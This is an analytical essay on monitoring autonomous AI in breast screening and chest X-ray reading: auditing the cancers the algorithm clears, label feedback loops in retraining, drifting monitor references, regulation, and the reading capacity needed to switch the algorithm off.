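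A weaker reader can still catch a stronger algorithm's misses if the two overlook different cancers. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with Google's algorithm. The reader and the algorithm together found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but they also missed 40 that the two humans had found, 35 of which were high-risk. A programme that stopped human reading because its algorithm was better on average would miss cancers like these without knowing it.

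### A reader who is consistently wrong

Some of the dispute disappears if the purpose of an audit is to detect a change. A reader who always misses a third of the cancers will underestimate the number that the algorithm clears, but by the same proportion every year. If M is the number of cancers among the cleared examinations and r is the share that readers catch, then

apparent change = (r₂ / r₁) × (M₂ / M₁)

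where 1 and 2 stand for two periods. When r stays the same, it cancels out. The table assumes that radiologists in the example programme read all 60,000 cleared mammograms, so that the size of the sample plays no part. The first four rows involve the same fault, and the last has none.

| Reader | Found in year 1 | Found in year 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every cancer | 21 of 21 | 63 of 63 | ×3 |
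| Always catches two-thirds | 14 of 21 | 42 of 63 | ×3 |
| Slips from two-thirds to one-third | 14 of 21 | 21 of 63 | ×1.5 |
| Catches two-thirds of the usual misses but only one-sixth of the new ones | 14 of 21 | 21 of 63 | ×1.5 |
| Improves from one-third to two-thirds, no fault | 7 of 21 | 14 of 21 | ×2 |

For detecting drift, a reader whose accuracy stays constant is therefore as good as a perfect one, except that the counts are smaller. But a reader whose accuracy falls can make a tripling of the AI's misses look like a rise of only 50%, and one whose accuracy improves can make the AI seem to be getting worse when it isn't.

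Readers may be steadier than algorithms when equipment changes. In Scotland, the software upgrade roughly tripled Mia's recall rate, while the first human reader's barely changed. A stable recall rate doesn't prove that the reader found the same share of cancers, though, and readers' performance can change for other reasons. In London, human readers became more specific between 2016 and 2023, especially at one of the two services. Quinn and colleagues found that the extra women recalled by readers with high recall rates tended to differ from reader to reader, so a change of auditors could alter which cancers the audit finds.

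Working with AI may change readers too. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which radiologists could be misled by wrong or missing software prompts. It also cites a before-and-after study in which doctors who had begun using AI routinely found fewer precancerous growths in the bowel when working without it than they had before. According to the review, the evidence is too limited to show how common, large or lasting the harm is.

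Autonomous reporting changes the mix of mammograms that radiologists read. In the example programme, the algorithm removes most of the normal ones, so cancer would be present in 1.7% of the mammograms on their list instead of 0.7%. If the low-prevalence effect works in reverse, radiologists would become more willing to suspect cancer. A programme should therefore compare its audits with earlier audits from after the algorithm went live, not with readings from before.

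Assuming that auditors stay consistent is reasonable when looking for a serious fault, but not a small one. If auditors went from missing 12% of cancers to missing 30%, as in the two parts of the experiment by Evans and colleagues, their decline would hide a rise of about a quarter in the algorithm's misses, but Fault B would still appear as a 2.4-fold increase.

Hiding known cancers in the reading list lets us measure the share of cancers that auditors catch instead of assuming it. If that share fell from two-thirds to one-third, auditors would find about 20 of 60 planted cancers instead of 40. Evans and colleagues suggest their method for routine quality checks, although they found it laborious to create the false records and keep them out of the official ones. Planted cancers would not help with the fourth row of the table, where readers have difficulty with a new kind of cancer, because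 the planted ones resemble those the algorithm used to miss.

Consistency helps less with chest X-rays, where there is no biopsy to rule out false alarms. Suppose auditors read 3,000 cleared films and disagree with the algorithm on 130, of which only about five matter, as in the Birmingham study. If the serious misses tripled, the total would rise to about 140. The 125 harmless disagreements cancel out on average when the hospital compares one year with the next, but their number varies by about 11 a year by chance, enough to hide an increase of about 10. Somebody therefore has to sort the serious disagreements from the rest.

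### Combining several references

A panel of readers is the usual remedy for one person's mistakes, but it's an inefficient way to search for missed cancers. In Quinn and colleagues' data, the first reader recalled 3,513 of the women with cancer, and adding the second reader raised the total by 12%, to 3,931. With the same number of readings, an audit could instead cover twice as many cleared examinations, reading each once, which would double the number of cancers it finds. The second reader might add more among cancers that an algorithm has cleared, if those are harder to see, but probably not enough to make double reading the better choice.

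Panels are more useful for judging disagreements. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran an algorithm in silent mode at several centres, where it agreed with radiologists that 18.5% of X-rays were normal. Experts reread the cases on which the two disagreed, removed 412 labelling errors caused by software misreading the radiologists' reports, and found 31 clinically significant misses. Without the reread, errors in the reference would have far outnumbered the misses.

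A second algorithm can also work alongside a human reader. A human reader's judgement can vary with fatigue and with how rare cancer is, but an algorithm that is never updated always gives the same image the same score. However, a new mammography machine may shift the algorithm's scores, while a human reader will probably adapt. Because the two have different weaknesses, a programme that counts every biopsy-confirmed cancer that either one finds will miss fewer than it would with one alone, though it will still miss cancers that are invisible on the mammogram.

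For chest X-rays, a hospital could give CT scans to a sample of patients whose films the algorithm has cleared. CT shows far more than an X-ray, so an abnormal CT doesn't always mean the algorithm missed something visible on the X-ray. In *The Utility of Computed Tomography of the Chest*, 14 of 17 leukaemia patients with a normal chest X-ray had an abnormal CT, though four of those had nothing clinically significant. These patients were very ill, and abnormal CTs would be much less common among patients referred by a GP, but some would still show findings invisible on the X-ray.

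*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* deals with this in two steps. Radiologists first looked for seven abnormalities on CT scans taken within 14 days of the X-ray, or within two days for conditions that change quickly, such as fluid in the lungs. They then decided whether each abnormality was visible on the X-ray. Only the second step establishes which abnormalities the algorithm could have found, and it again depends on human judgement. The radiologists made these decisions by consensus, so they could not measure how often they would have disagreed.

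Using CT scans that doctors have already ordered would cost little, but the sample would be biased because doctors order CT for patients they are worried about. Scanning a random sample would avoid this bias, but it would expose people who probably have nothing wrong with them to extra radiation.

### A study that could settle the dispute

Much of the argument rests on calculations and archived images. A screening programme could test it directly by letting its algorithm sort examinations as it would in service, while radiologists who did not know the algorithm's results read every one. Any woman with a suspicious mammogram would still be called back, so nobody would depend on the algorithm alone. Separate teams would run the automatic monitoring, the outcome counts and a sampling audit without seeing the full set of readings. The organisers would then compare when each team raised an alarm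 with when any fault began.

If radiologists caught 85% of the cancers among the example programme's cleared examinations, they would find one or two a month before Fault B and four or five after it. A CUSUM chart of those findings would usually detect the increase within two or three months, fast enough to serve as a benchmark for the other methods.

A real fault might not occur during the study, so the organisers would need to plant some, which they could do safely in copies of the data. To imitate Fault B, they would lower the scores of 42 cancers in the copy sent to the monitoring teams and leave the women's care unchanged. Programmes that already use two readers for every mammogram could run the study with little extra reading. Counting interval cancers would take another few years, but it would also reveal some of the cancers the radiologists had missed.

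No published study appears to combine all of this, although several contain parts of it. The silent trial by Storey and colleagues includes the full human reading. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, includes much of the monitoring. It tracked incoming images, ran CUSUM charts on the algorithm's outputs and measured agreement between people and the algorithm. The charts signalled few drift events, and agreement varied from site to site. It was a computer-based study rather than a live service with autonomous reporting, so it can't show which monitor would have detected a missed cancer.

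A Spanish trial came closer to autonomous reporting. It compared standard double reading with a partly autonomous system among 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The algorithm classified roughly 70% of examinations as normal without a radiologist (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Screening with the algorithm found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.3 for double reading, and recalled 14.8% more women. These results support the algorithm's safety during the trial, but they don't show how quickly anyone would have noticed if its performance had declined.

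The largest opportunity to compare monitoring methods is EDITH, a British trial that plans to include about 700,000 women. AI and one specialist will examine each mammogram in place of the usual two radiologists, according to RMF24's *Największe takie badania na świecie. Zaproszenie dla 700 tysięcy kobiet*, a Polish news report. The trial's stated aim is to learn how far AI can help find cancer early and avoid false alarms. But because a person will read every mammogram, its organisers could also compare monitoring methods by recording which examinations the algorithm would have cleared and running the monitors alongside.

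## Can an algorithm be retrained on examinations it has filtered?

When a hospital finds that its algorithm has got worse, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent examinations, so that it learns what images from new scanners or new patients look like. Retraining requires examinations with known answers, but under autonomous reporting a radiologist reads only the examinations the algorithm selects, and the rest are archived with the label "normal". A new version trained on that archive can inherit the fault the hospital is trying to fix.

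### How missed cancers become normal examples

In the example programme, the loop after Fault B would run like this:

1. The algorithm clears 60,000 mammograms in a year, 63 of which show a visible cancer. All 60,000 enter the archive with a normal report.
2. Radiologists read the other 40,000 and find 637 cancers.
3. The manufacturer trains the next version on the archive, where the 63 missed cancers count as healthy breasts.
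4. The next version gives similar tumours low scores and clears them, so they enter the following year's archive as normal too.

Let g(x) be 1 if the old version passes image x to a radiologist and 0 if it clears it. If radiologists find every cancer that reaches them, then

P(archive label is cancer | x) = g(x) × P(cancer | x)

The right-hand side is zero for every image the old version cleared, however suspicious the image would look to a radiologist. A network that fitted the archive perfectly would therefore clear all of those images too.

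Real networks generalise from similar images, so retraining can cure the fault if the tumours look distinctive but entrench it if they look more like ordinary tissue. Suppose Fault B affects one type of tumour that 60 women a year have, and the algorithm now passes 15 of these tumours to radiologists and clears 45. Suppose also that the new network cannot tell them from a group of similar-looking healthy breasts, which is larger the more ordinary the tumours look. With correct labels, the network would learn a probability of cancer of 60 divided by the size of the whole group, but from the archive it would learn 15 divided by the same number. At the operating point of 0.003 used earlier, correct labels would keep these tumours above the threshold in a group of up to 20,000 mammograms, but the archive would do so only up to 5,000.

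The manufacturer could leave the cleared examinations out of the training data, which would remove the false labels but distort the data in another way. Cancer is present in 1.6% of the remaining 40,000 mammograms instead of 0.7%, and the healthy breasts among them are the ones the old version rated as suspicious. The next version would be trained on few ordinary mammograms and none of the 63 missed cancers.

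### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* gives this difficulty its name and uses bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases him, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. In breast screening, the algorithm takes the judge's place. Its archive is worse than the court's in one respect, because a jailed defendant has no recorded outcome, while a woman whose cancer the algorithm cleared is wrongly recorded as cancer-free.

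The paper works around the problem by using differences between judges, some of whom release defendants whom others would jail. An algorithm with one fixed threshold doesn't provide this variation.

Standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail too, even when the data include everything that influenced the decision, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). Weighting the labelled cases, as in an enriched audit, cannot help because radiologists have not labelled any mammograms below the operating point.

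### Experiments on error amplification

A group in Toronto has simulated what happens when engineers keep retraining a model on data that its own mistakes have altered, which the group calls error amplification. The main experiments use two decades of intensive care records from Boston and a model that predicts which patients will die. When the model wrongly predicts death, the simulated doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the record appears to confirm the prediction.

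Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, trained a model on patients from 1996 and 1997 and compared three policies up to 2019. Updating the model on correctly labelled data gave much better results than never updating it, but when the model's mistakes had altered the labels, the frozen model did better. In a separate run that began with a false positive rate of 20%, that rate rose with each update while the AUC stayed steady, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the rise.

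In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined what makes a model's errors build up faster across updates. To represent fully autonomous decisions, they assumed that every mistake the model made altered a label. Their largest neural network eventually outperformed their simplest model when labels were clean, but deteriorated much faster than it when labels were altered and the false positive rate was 20%. The larger network was flexible enough to learn the wrong labels. Frequent updates did extra damage only when older data were discarded.

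Software could not reliably identify the false labels, and on a set of credit records, three detection methods did no better than chance. On the hospital data, the crudest remedy, discarding every new case that the model had predicted to be positive, worked best. The equivalent in screening is to discard every cleared examination, which has the drawback described above.

These experiments altered labels through false alarms, whereas autonomous reporting alters them through misses. Adam and colleagues state that the results also apply to misses, but the example programme has far fewer wrong labels. In intensive care, about 10% of patients died, and a 20% false positive rate mislabelled about another 18% of patients. In the example programme, 63 labels in 100,000 are wrong, so a general collapse like the simulated one is unlikely in breast screening. However, the wrong labels cover 9% of the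 visible cancers, and if they are concentrated in one type of tumour, the next version of the algorithm may keep missing that type.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect for CHARTwatch, a model in use at a Toronto hospital that warns staff about patients likely to deteriorate. The team reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often a warning prevented harm, then simulated retraining with a range of values based on that estimate. The AUC changed by less than 2% at any one update, but the losses added up over time. Successful warnings create wrong labels, because a patient saved by a warning looks like a false alarm in the records. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) describes the same mechanism for risk scores in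 general.

### Training on AI-written reports

The most direct evidence for imaging is a 2026 preprint by He, Xiang and colleagues, *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a report-writing model on 9,781 chest X-rays and their reports. They then trained a second generation on the same X-rays with the first generation's reports, and continued this way for four generations.

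The share of reports that declared "no acute findings" when disease was present rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of fluid around the lungs fell from 83% to almost zero. By the fourth generation only 0.9% of the reports were unique, although their average length stayed at about 68 words. Using real X-rays throughout did not prevent the harm from bad labels.

The preprint reports that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the last generation reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. The test was also harsher than autonomous reporting, because no human-written report entered the training data after the first round.

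In a related test on report text alone, He and colleagues mixed real reports into the training data and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text. After four generations, perplexity was 39 times its starting value without real reports, but about 1.5 times with 25% real reports. Radiologists in the example programme would still report 40% of the mammograms, but this larger share would not offer the same protection because it would include none of the examinations that the algorithm had cleared.

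### When the monitor's reference moves

A similar loop can develop in the monitoring software. Many hospitals will want to move the monitor's reference period forward because patients and equipment change for harmless reasons. If the algorithm's performance drifts slowly, the reference drifts with it.

Suppose the example programme's normal-call rate starts at 60% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. One monitor compares each month with a fixed reference, the three months before the drift began. Another compares each month with the previous three.

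| Month of drift | Normal-call rate | Gap from the fixed reference | Gap from the previous three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 61.2% | 1.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 12 | 62.4% | 2.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 24 | 64.8% | 4.8 points | 0.4 points |

The standard error of either comparison is about 0.6 points. If the alarm is set at three standard errors, comparison with the fixed reference would detect the drift by about the tenth month. Comparison with the moving reference would have roughly a one-in-five chance of raising even one alarm in two years. By the end of those two years, the algorithm would be clearing 4,800 more mammograms a year.

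The adaptive reference that Rafael-Palou and colleagues tested stops taking in new results when the monitor detects drift, but slow drift rarely triggers that rule. Their simulations injected drift of fixed strength, so they don't show how the rule copes with a gradual change. Their reference is a weighted mixture:

reference = λ × original results + (1 − λ) × the site's recent results

The weight λ shrinks over time. If the hospital kept λ at or above one half, the gap would always be at least half the total drift. After two years, half the drift is 2.4 points, or about four standard errors.

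Retraining an algorithm means a hospital must change its reference, even if it wanted a fixed one, because the new version may score every image differently. The hospital can avoid collecting new reference images by running the new version on stored images from the original reference period.

### Correcting the labels

The simplest precaution is to record in the archive which version of the algorithm cleared an examination, instead of recording the examination as normal. He and colleagues recommend permanent tags of this kind for all AI-generated content. With these tags, the manufacturer at least knows which labels to distrust.

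Labels improve when people read a random sample of the cleared studies. Adam and colleagues found that a model kept its performance better when people corrected a random half of its mistakes than when a stricter threshold halved the number of mistakes. But an audit of 5% of the example programme's cleared mammograms would correct only about three of the 63 false labels each year. Those cancers are more useful for testing a new version than for training it.

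Later diagnoses would correct more labels, but slowly. If half of the 63 missed cancers were diagnosed before the next screening round, the programme could relabel about 31 of them. At the rate suggested by the MASAI trial, it could relabel only about nine. The full count takes three years, so the manufacturer would have to retrain without the newest images, which it needs after a change of scanner.

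A short return to full human reading is the quickest solution. Eight weeks of it would supply about 108 visible cancers, regardless of how the algorithm scored them. But if only one of the ten machines had changed, eight weeks on that machine would supply about 11.

### Testing a new version against the old

A locked test set, which the manufacturer never uses for training, can reveal an inherited fault only if it contains cancers that the algorithm would clear. Cancers collected during autonomous reporting make a misleading test because the old version flagged nearly all of them. Suppose the old version flagged 637 cancers and missed 63, and a new version would find 50 of the missed cancers but clear five of the flagged ones. The new version would catch 45 more cancers, yet it would score worse than the old version on the 637 recorded cancers. The test set should therefore come from a period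 when radiologists read every study, or from a random audit.

Running both versions on the same images makes the comparison more sensitive. If b is the number of cancers that only the old version catches and c the number that only the new one catches, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

measures the difference in standard errors. On 100 cancers, an update that introduced Fault B would typically give b = 6 and c = 0, so z is about 2.4. Six differences in the same direction would occur by chance only once in 64 times. If the programme tested each version on a different 100 cancers, it would see three misses against nine, which chance would produce about one time in 15.

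Someone should also review each cancer that the previous version detected and the new one misses. Retraining a deployed model on data that includes its own output can make it more useful overall while amplifying its biases, as *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows for image classification and language models. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* criticises the usual practice of judging updates only by aggregate performance, which can hide new errors.

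Like any test on images from the old mammography machine, this comparison cannot reveal a fault that a new machine causes.

### The case for careful updating

Freezing an algorithm also has drawbacks. In 2020 experiments by Adam and colleagues, a frozen model performed much worse than one updated on correct labels, and a screening programme cannot prevent changes in its machines and patients. Supporters of updating conclude that a hospital should keep its labels accurate and continue retraining.

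Some evidence from imaging supports updating algorithms. In Moscow, Vasilev and colleagues saw a mammography product's AUC rise from 0.83 to 0.92 over nearly two and a half years of updates. Specificity rose from 70% to 91%, but sensitivity rose only from 84% to 88%, or about two more cancers detected among the 50 in the test. Radiologists made every final reading throughout, so the algorithm never decided which mammograms got a human label.

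*ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that checks imaging classifiers and retrains those that have declined. Eight of 18 classifiers had lost more than 5% on at least one measure. In the most successful cases, retraining brought the classifiers back to within about 2% of their starting values. Only one of the five datasets followed patients over time, so most of the declines were chance differences between samples. The system also needs correct labels. Tzanis and Klontzas suggest extracting these from radiologists' reports, but examinations the algorithm has cleared don't have such reports.

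American regulation allows manufacturers to update algorithms through predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it intends to make, how it will train and test each one, and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that stay within it without a new application for each.

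For an algorithm that clears examinations, the plan could require human labels for a random share of the cleared examinations and a test set from before autonomous reporting began. It should also require a comparison of every update with the first authorised version. If the plan instead allowed each version to lose up to two points of sensitivity against its predecessor, three updates could lower the example programme's sensitivity from 97% to 91%, the same loss as Fault B, with every release inside the limit.

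## Who must watch the algorithm, and who can switch it off?

A cap on how much sensitivity an update may lose protects patients only if somebody can measure the loss, and several organisations usually hold the necessary records. In St. Gallen, the manufacturer knew which makes of machine had supplied its training images, each site knew which machine it used, and the screening programme knew which women had cancer. Researchers discovered the low scores on the Philips machine only when they combined these records.

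### Who holds the data

| Method | Records it needs | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment log | Machine models and software versions | Hospital or screening site |
| Image monitoring | Images and file headers | Hospital |
| Normal-call rates and score histograms | Every score, with the algorithm's version and threshold | Vendor, hospital or both |
| Cancers found at screening | Radiologists' decisions and biopsy results | Screening programme |
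| Interval cancers | Later diagnoses, wherever doctors make them | Cancer registry |
| Sampling audit | Cleared images, and radiologists to read them | Hospital or screening programme |

A vendor that runs its algorithm as an online service may see the scores change within a week, but it doesn't learn which women turn out to have cancer. The cancer registry has the diagnoses but no scores, so its staff cannot tell whether the algorithm or a radiologist missed a cancer. The hospital has the images and could in principle collect the scores and diagnoses, but it cannot look inside the model and may not hear about diagnoses made elsewhere.

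Privacy law stops hospitals from sending everything to the vendor, and vendors guard the details of their models. One European radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the biggest challenge in monitoring was getting agreement within the hospital on which data it could share. An American radiologist doubted that image files record patients' demographics well enough to show whether an algorithm performs worse for some groups.

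### European law

European law places the duty to watch a device mainly on its manufacturer. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), which governs medical devices, the manufacturer must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the device's lifetime and correct any problems it finds. The regulation as adopted in 2017 attaches several specific duties:

- The manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if a patient has died or unexpectedly become much worse. If it is unsure whether an incident qualifies, it must report it anyway.
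- It must report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents that could upset the balance of benefit and risk. The manufacturer itself sets out the statistical method in its surveillance plan.
- When it corrects a fault in devices already in use, it must send users a notice that explains the risk and what they should do.
- For class IIb products, such as ChestLink and Vara's, it must write a safety report and update it at least once a year.

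National authorities can step into the manufacturer's investigation of a serious incident or open their own. They have less information when no incident is known. For class III devices, the highest-risk class, the manufacturer submits its annual report to an electronic system that the authorities can read. For class IIb devices, it gives the report to the notified body (the organisation that certified the device), and to authorities only if they ask. The surveillance rules don't entitle hospitals to see the report, so a screening programme that wants the figures has to ask for them in its contract.

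The reporting duties depend on somebody linking a missed cancer to the algorithm. If doctors traced and reported one missed cancer in ten, the manufacturer in the example programme would receive about two reports in a normal year and six after Fault B, as many cancers as a 10% random audit would be expected to find. If they reported only one in a hundred, the manufacturer would more likely than not receive no reports, even in a year with the fault.

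The EU's AI Act adds duties for hospitals. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses such a system to monitor it. If the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer and the authorities. This duty to suspend comes closest to a legal answer on who must switch the algorithm off.

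None of this applies to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Article 72, which requires manufacturers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, is outside the postponed chapter, but it cannot apply to medical devices until the rule that classes them as high-risk takes effect on the same day. Vara described its monitoring system as the human oversight that the Act will require, and The Next Web concluded that the company was "early rather than compliant".

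The July amendment also delays the Act's effect on products already on sale. A system that reaches the market before August 2028 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, probably including an algorithm built for a public screening service, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers need not meet overlapping duties. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not the hospital's duties under Article 26.

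The division of duties could change again under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would simplify the device rules and amend the list of product laws that the AI Act refers to.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

No general rule in the United States requires anyone to check an imaging algorithm's accuracy continuously. According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, the FDA's oversight after release is based on manufacturers' reports of deaths and serious injuries, studies the agency has required, and general device safety.

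The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges the gap, noting that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. The FDA asked what triggers a closer assessment, how hospitals respond when performance declines, and how they balance expert review against automatic monitoring. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA said the request was for discussion only and was neither draft nor final guidance, so it placed no new duty on manufacturers or hospitals.

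The Royal College of Radiologists runs a voluntary registry of the AI that UK hospitals use, but according to Chow and colleagues, the registry doesn't record how well the algorithms perform.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a test of a more ambitious arrangement, which monitored chest X-ray algorithms from two outside companies at two National Health Service trusts. Each trust processed its own data, so patient records did not have to leave the hospital. Agreement between people and the algorithms stayed level at one trust over three months and rose at the other. A rise could mean that the algorithm was doing better or that radiologists were starting to defer to it. If the algorithms cleared X-rays without a radiologist, the trusts could still monitor images and scores, but they could not measure agreement on the cleared X-rays.

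### Registries that pool results

The American College of Radiology (ACR) compares hospitals through its registry, Assess-AI. Each site submits the algorithm's results, details of the scan, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report. The site can then compare how often its algorithm agrees with findings extracted from the reports against the national rate and the rates at facilities similar in region, type, trauma level and urban or rural setting.

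The ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* list fees from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and locations, plus $500 for first-time registration with ACR's data registries. That is cheap compared with building a monitor. The FAQs don't include the number of participating sites. AHRA, an association of imaging managers, writes that thousands of facilities take part in ACR's older registries and that many of these facilities could add Assess-AI without new infrastructure.

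ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth", but when an algorithm reports on its own, those findings no longer come from a radiologist. If the registry treated the algorithm's reports like any others, a site whose radiologists stopped reading would appear to improve and overtake sites that still read every study. The registry would have to mark these reports and leave them out.

The problem has not arisen for mammograms, because the 12 uses listed by ACR (2026) include brain haemorrhage, collapsed lung and breast density but not cancer detection on mammograms. Some of the data would still be useful without a radiologist. Sites already submit the scanner, protocol and software version, and ACR could compare the normal-call rates of sites with the same machine. The national dashboard in the ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* would be too coarse, since it groups all vendors together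 and updates once a month.

Sweden has built a platform, VAI-B, that checks algorithms against diagnoses instead of radiologists' reports. It runs companies' algorithms on mammograms from Swedish hospitals, so the companies never receive the images, and it takes the outcomes from the national breast cancer register. Vinnova's *Incubator for national platforms for systematic validation of AI in diagnostic imaging* (2025), a summary by the project's members for Sweden's innovation agency, reports that the platform evaluated four AI providers on data from five regions. The project ended in December 2024. Its members concluded that such a platform could take the legal form of a quality register.

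This design works without a radiologist's report because the register records a cancer however it was found. Its archive is especially valuable because it comes from years when two radiologists read every mammogram. Any manufacturer's new version could be tested on the same cancers, including those the previous version would have cleared.

The archive is less useful for assessing performance on a new mammography machine, because the platform would need recent images from that machine and several years of matching diagnoses. VAI-B is therefore a good place to test a version before release, but once the algorithm is in use, VAI-B has the same delay as any other outcome count.

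### Who should run the monitor

Supporters of vendor-run monitoring can point out that the vendor knows the model best and sees many sites at once. The vendor Vara says it has more than half of Germany's organised breast screening, with over 250,000 screenings a month. Pooling data across sites could make some faults much easier to find. In the example programme, a chart for a single machine takes about seven months to detect Fault A. If ten machines at ten sites developed the same fault after the same software upgrade, a vendor that pooled their data would detect it in four to five weeks, which no single site could do.

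Hospitals also tend to lack the staff to monitor the AI themselves. Chow and colleagues found that a shortage of time and resources was the most common complaint, and one European radiologist had done the monitoring unpaid. They cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

A vendor that monitors its own algorithm is judging its own product, and one of the interviewed radiologists said that hospitals could not leave vendors to "mark their own homework". An American radiologist's vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback.

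Even an honest vendor has a conflict of interest, because every return to full reading takes away the saving its customers paid for. A company's figures can also be unreliable for ordinary reasons. The Next Web found that Vara had put its share of German screening at more than 50%, more than 60% and roughly 50% in three documents, and its monthly volume at 250,000 and 150,000 in two of them. A journalist could compare those marketing figures with one another, but a screening programme without its own data has nothing to compare with a vendor's report that its algorithm is performing well.

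Independent monitoring can be cheap while radiologists are still reading the studies. The prototype that Flanders and colleagues built from off-the-shelf software ran for nine months on about 16,000 brain scans from 18 hospitals. But like Assess-AI, it relies on radiologists' reports. The Mayo Clinic monitors its own algorithms, but it has had a dedicated software team since 2019, which few hospitals could copy.

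Under autonomous reporting, the independent part of monitoring has to include some reading by radiologists. In the German PRAIM study, 119 radiologists made at least 926,000 readings in 20 months, or about 4,700 each per year. At that pace, the example programme's larger audit of 9,000 readings a year would take two radiologists. A single hospital might struggle to spare them, but hospitals in a region could share them. Some of the radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues wanted regional imaging networks to take on governance and build common test sets, with help from medical physicists, who already check scanners.

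The vendor could sensibly keep the daily charts while the programme controls the audit, the archive of confirmed cancers and the limits that trigger a stop. The vendor would do the work that needs many sites and knowledge of the model, and people without a stake in the product would check whether it misses cancers.

### Setting the limits and deciding to restart

The choice of limit matters most for charts of single machines. At the decision limit of 5 standard deviations used earlier, ten such charts together raise about one false alarm a year. A limit of 8 would cut that to about one every 18 years, but detecting Fault A on one machine would take more than a year instead of seven months.

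A programme has little reason to accept the higher limit, because a false alarm that returns one machine to full reading for two weeks adds only about 230 readings. A vendor that charges for each examination, or that advertises how rarely its product switches off, might prefer the higher limit. This is the practical reason for a programme to insist on setting the limits, or at least on knowing them.

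The practice parameter that ACR approved in 2026 assigns oversight of the algorithm to a governance group of clinical, technical and compliance leaders. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for sonographers, advises departments to list in advance the events that require reassessing or suspending a tool. Chow and colleagues heard that hospitals often lack a definition of an "AI adverse event" or guidance on whom to tell about one.

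Switching off the algorithm should be easy, and there is a good case for letting the vendor's software, the hospital and the screening programme each do it alone. A committee that meets once a month is too slow, and the downside of a mistaken stop is extra reading for radiologists.

Restarting the algorithm needs more evidence than stopping it. With radiologists reading every mammogram, the example programme would take about 11 weeks to find the 150 cancers that Kelly and colleagues consider the minimum for measuring sensitivity. Until then, a normal-looking chart shows only that the scores have returned to their earlier level. The vendor should not be able to restart the algorithm based on the chart alone.

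### Finding enough radiologists

The example programme's algorithm clears 60,000 examinations a year. When it stops, all of them go back to radiologists, and the number of extra readings depends on how many people read each mammogram.

| Reading arrangement | Readings a year, algorithm on | Readings a year, algorithm off | Extra readings | Extra radiologists at PRAIM's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
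| One reader throughout | 40,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 13 |
| Two readers throughout | 80,000 | 200,000 | 120,000 | 26 |
| One reader normally, two after an alarm | 40,000 | 200,000 | 160,000 | 34 |

The PRAIM radiologists may also have read mammograms outside the study, in which case fewer people could do the work. The increase in workload is the same however fast radiologists read. If one radiologist reads each mammogram both before and after the algorithm stops, the programme needs two and a half times its usual readings from the day it stops.

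A programme that has let its radiologists go could not manage that. Suppose it has just enough readers for the 40,000 examinations, and they can temporarily work 25% more. They would read about 960 mammograms a week while 1,920 women were screened. After the 11 weeks needed to measure the algorithm's sensitivity, about 10,600 women would be waiting for a result. Even if the algorithm then restarted, the radiologists would have to keep up the extra work for about a year to clear the backlog. The programme's manager would be under strong pressure to restart early or to conclude that the alarm was false.

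Slowing invitations instead would raise the interval cancer count for a reason unrelated to the algorithm, just when the programme most needed to interpret that count.

Having two readers for each examination that the algorithm passes on would give the programme reserve capacity if it had to switch the algorithm off. These examinations require 80,000 readings a year. After an alarm, the programme could drop the second reading and have one radiologist read each of the 100,000 mammograms, which is only 25% more readings. The women whose mammograms the algorithm used to pass on would temporarily lose their second reader, and some cancers would be missed as a result, but that would be far better than leaving thousands of women without a result. A programme that uses autonomous reporting to move to a single reader as well gives up this reserve.

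The other way to reduce the burden is to switch off the algorithm for only some of the mammograms. If the alarm concerns one of the ten machines, about 115 mammograms a week return to readers, which adds 15% to the normal workload of a single-reading programme. Existing staff could absorb that. A faulty update would affect every machine, but the programme could go back to the previous version if the manufacturer still supported it. If nobody can trace the fault to a machine or a version, the programme has to return all of the algorithm's mammograms to readers.

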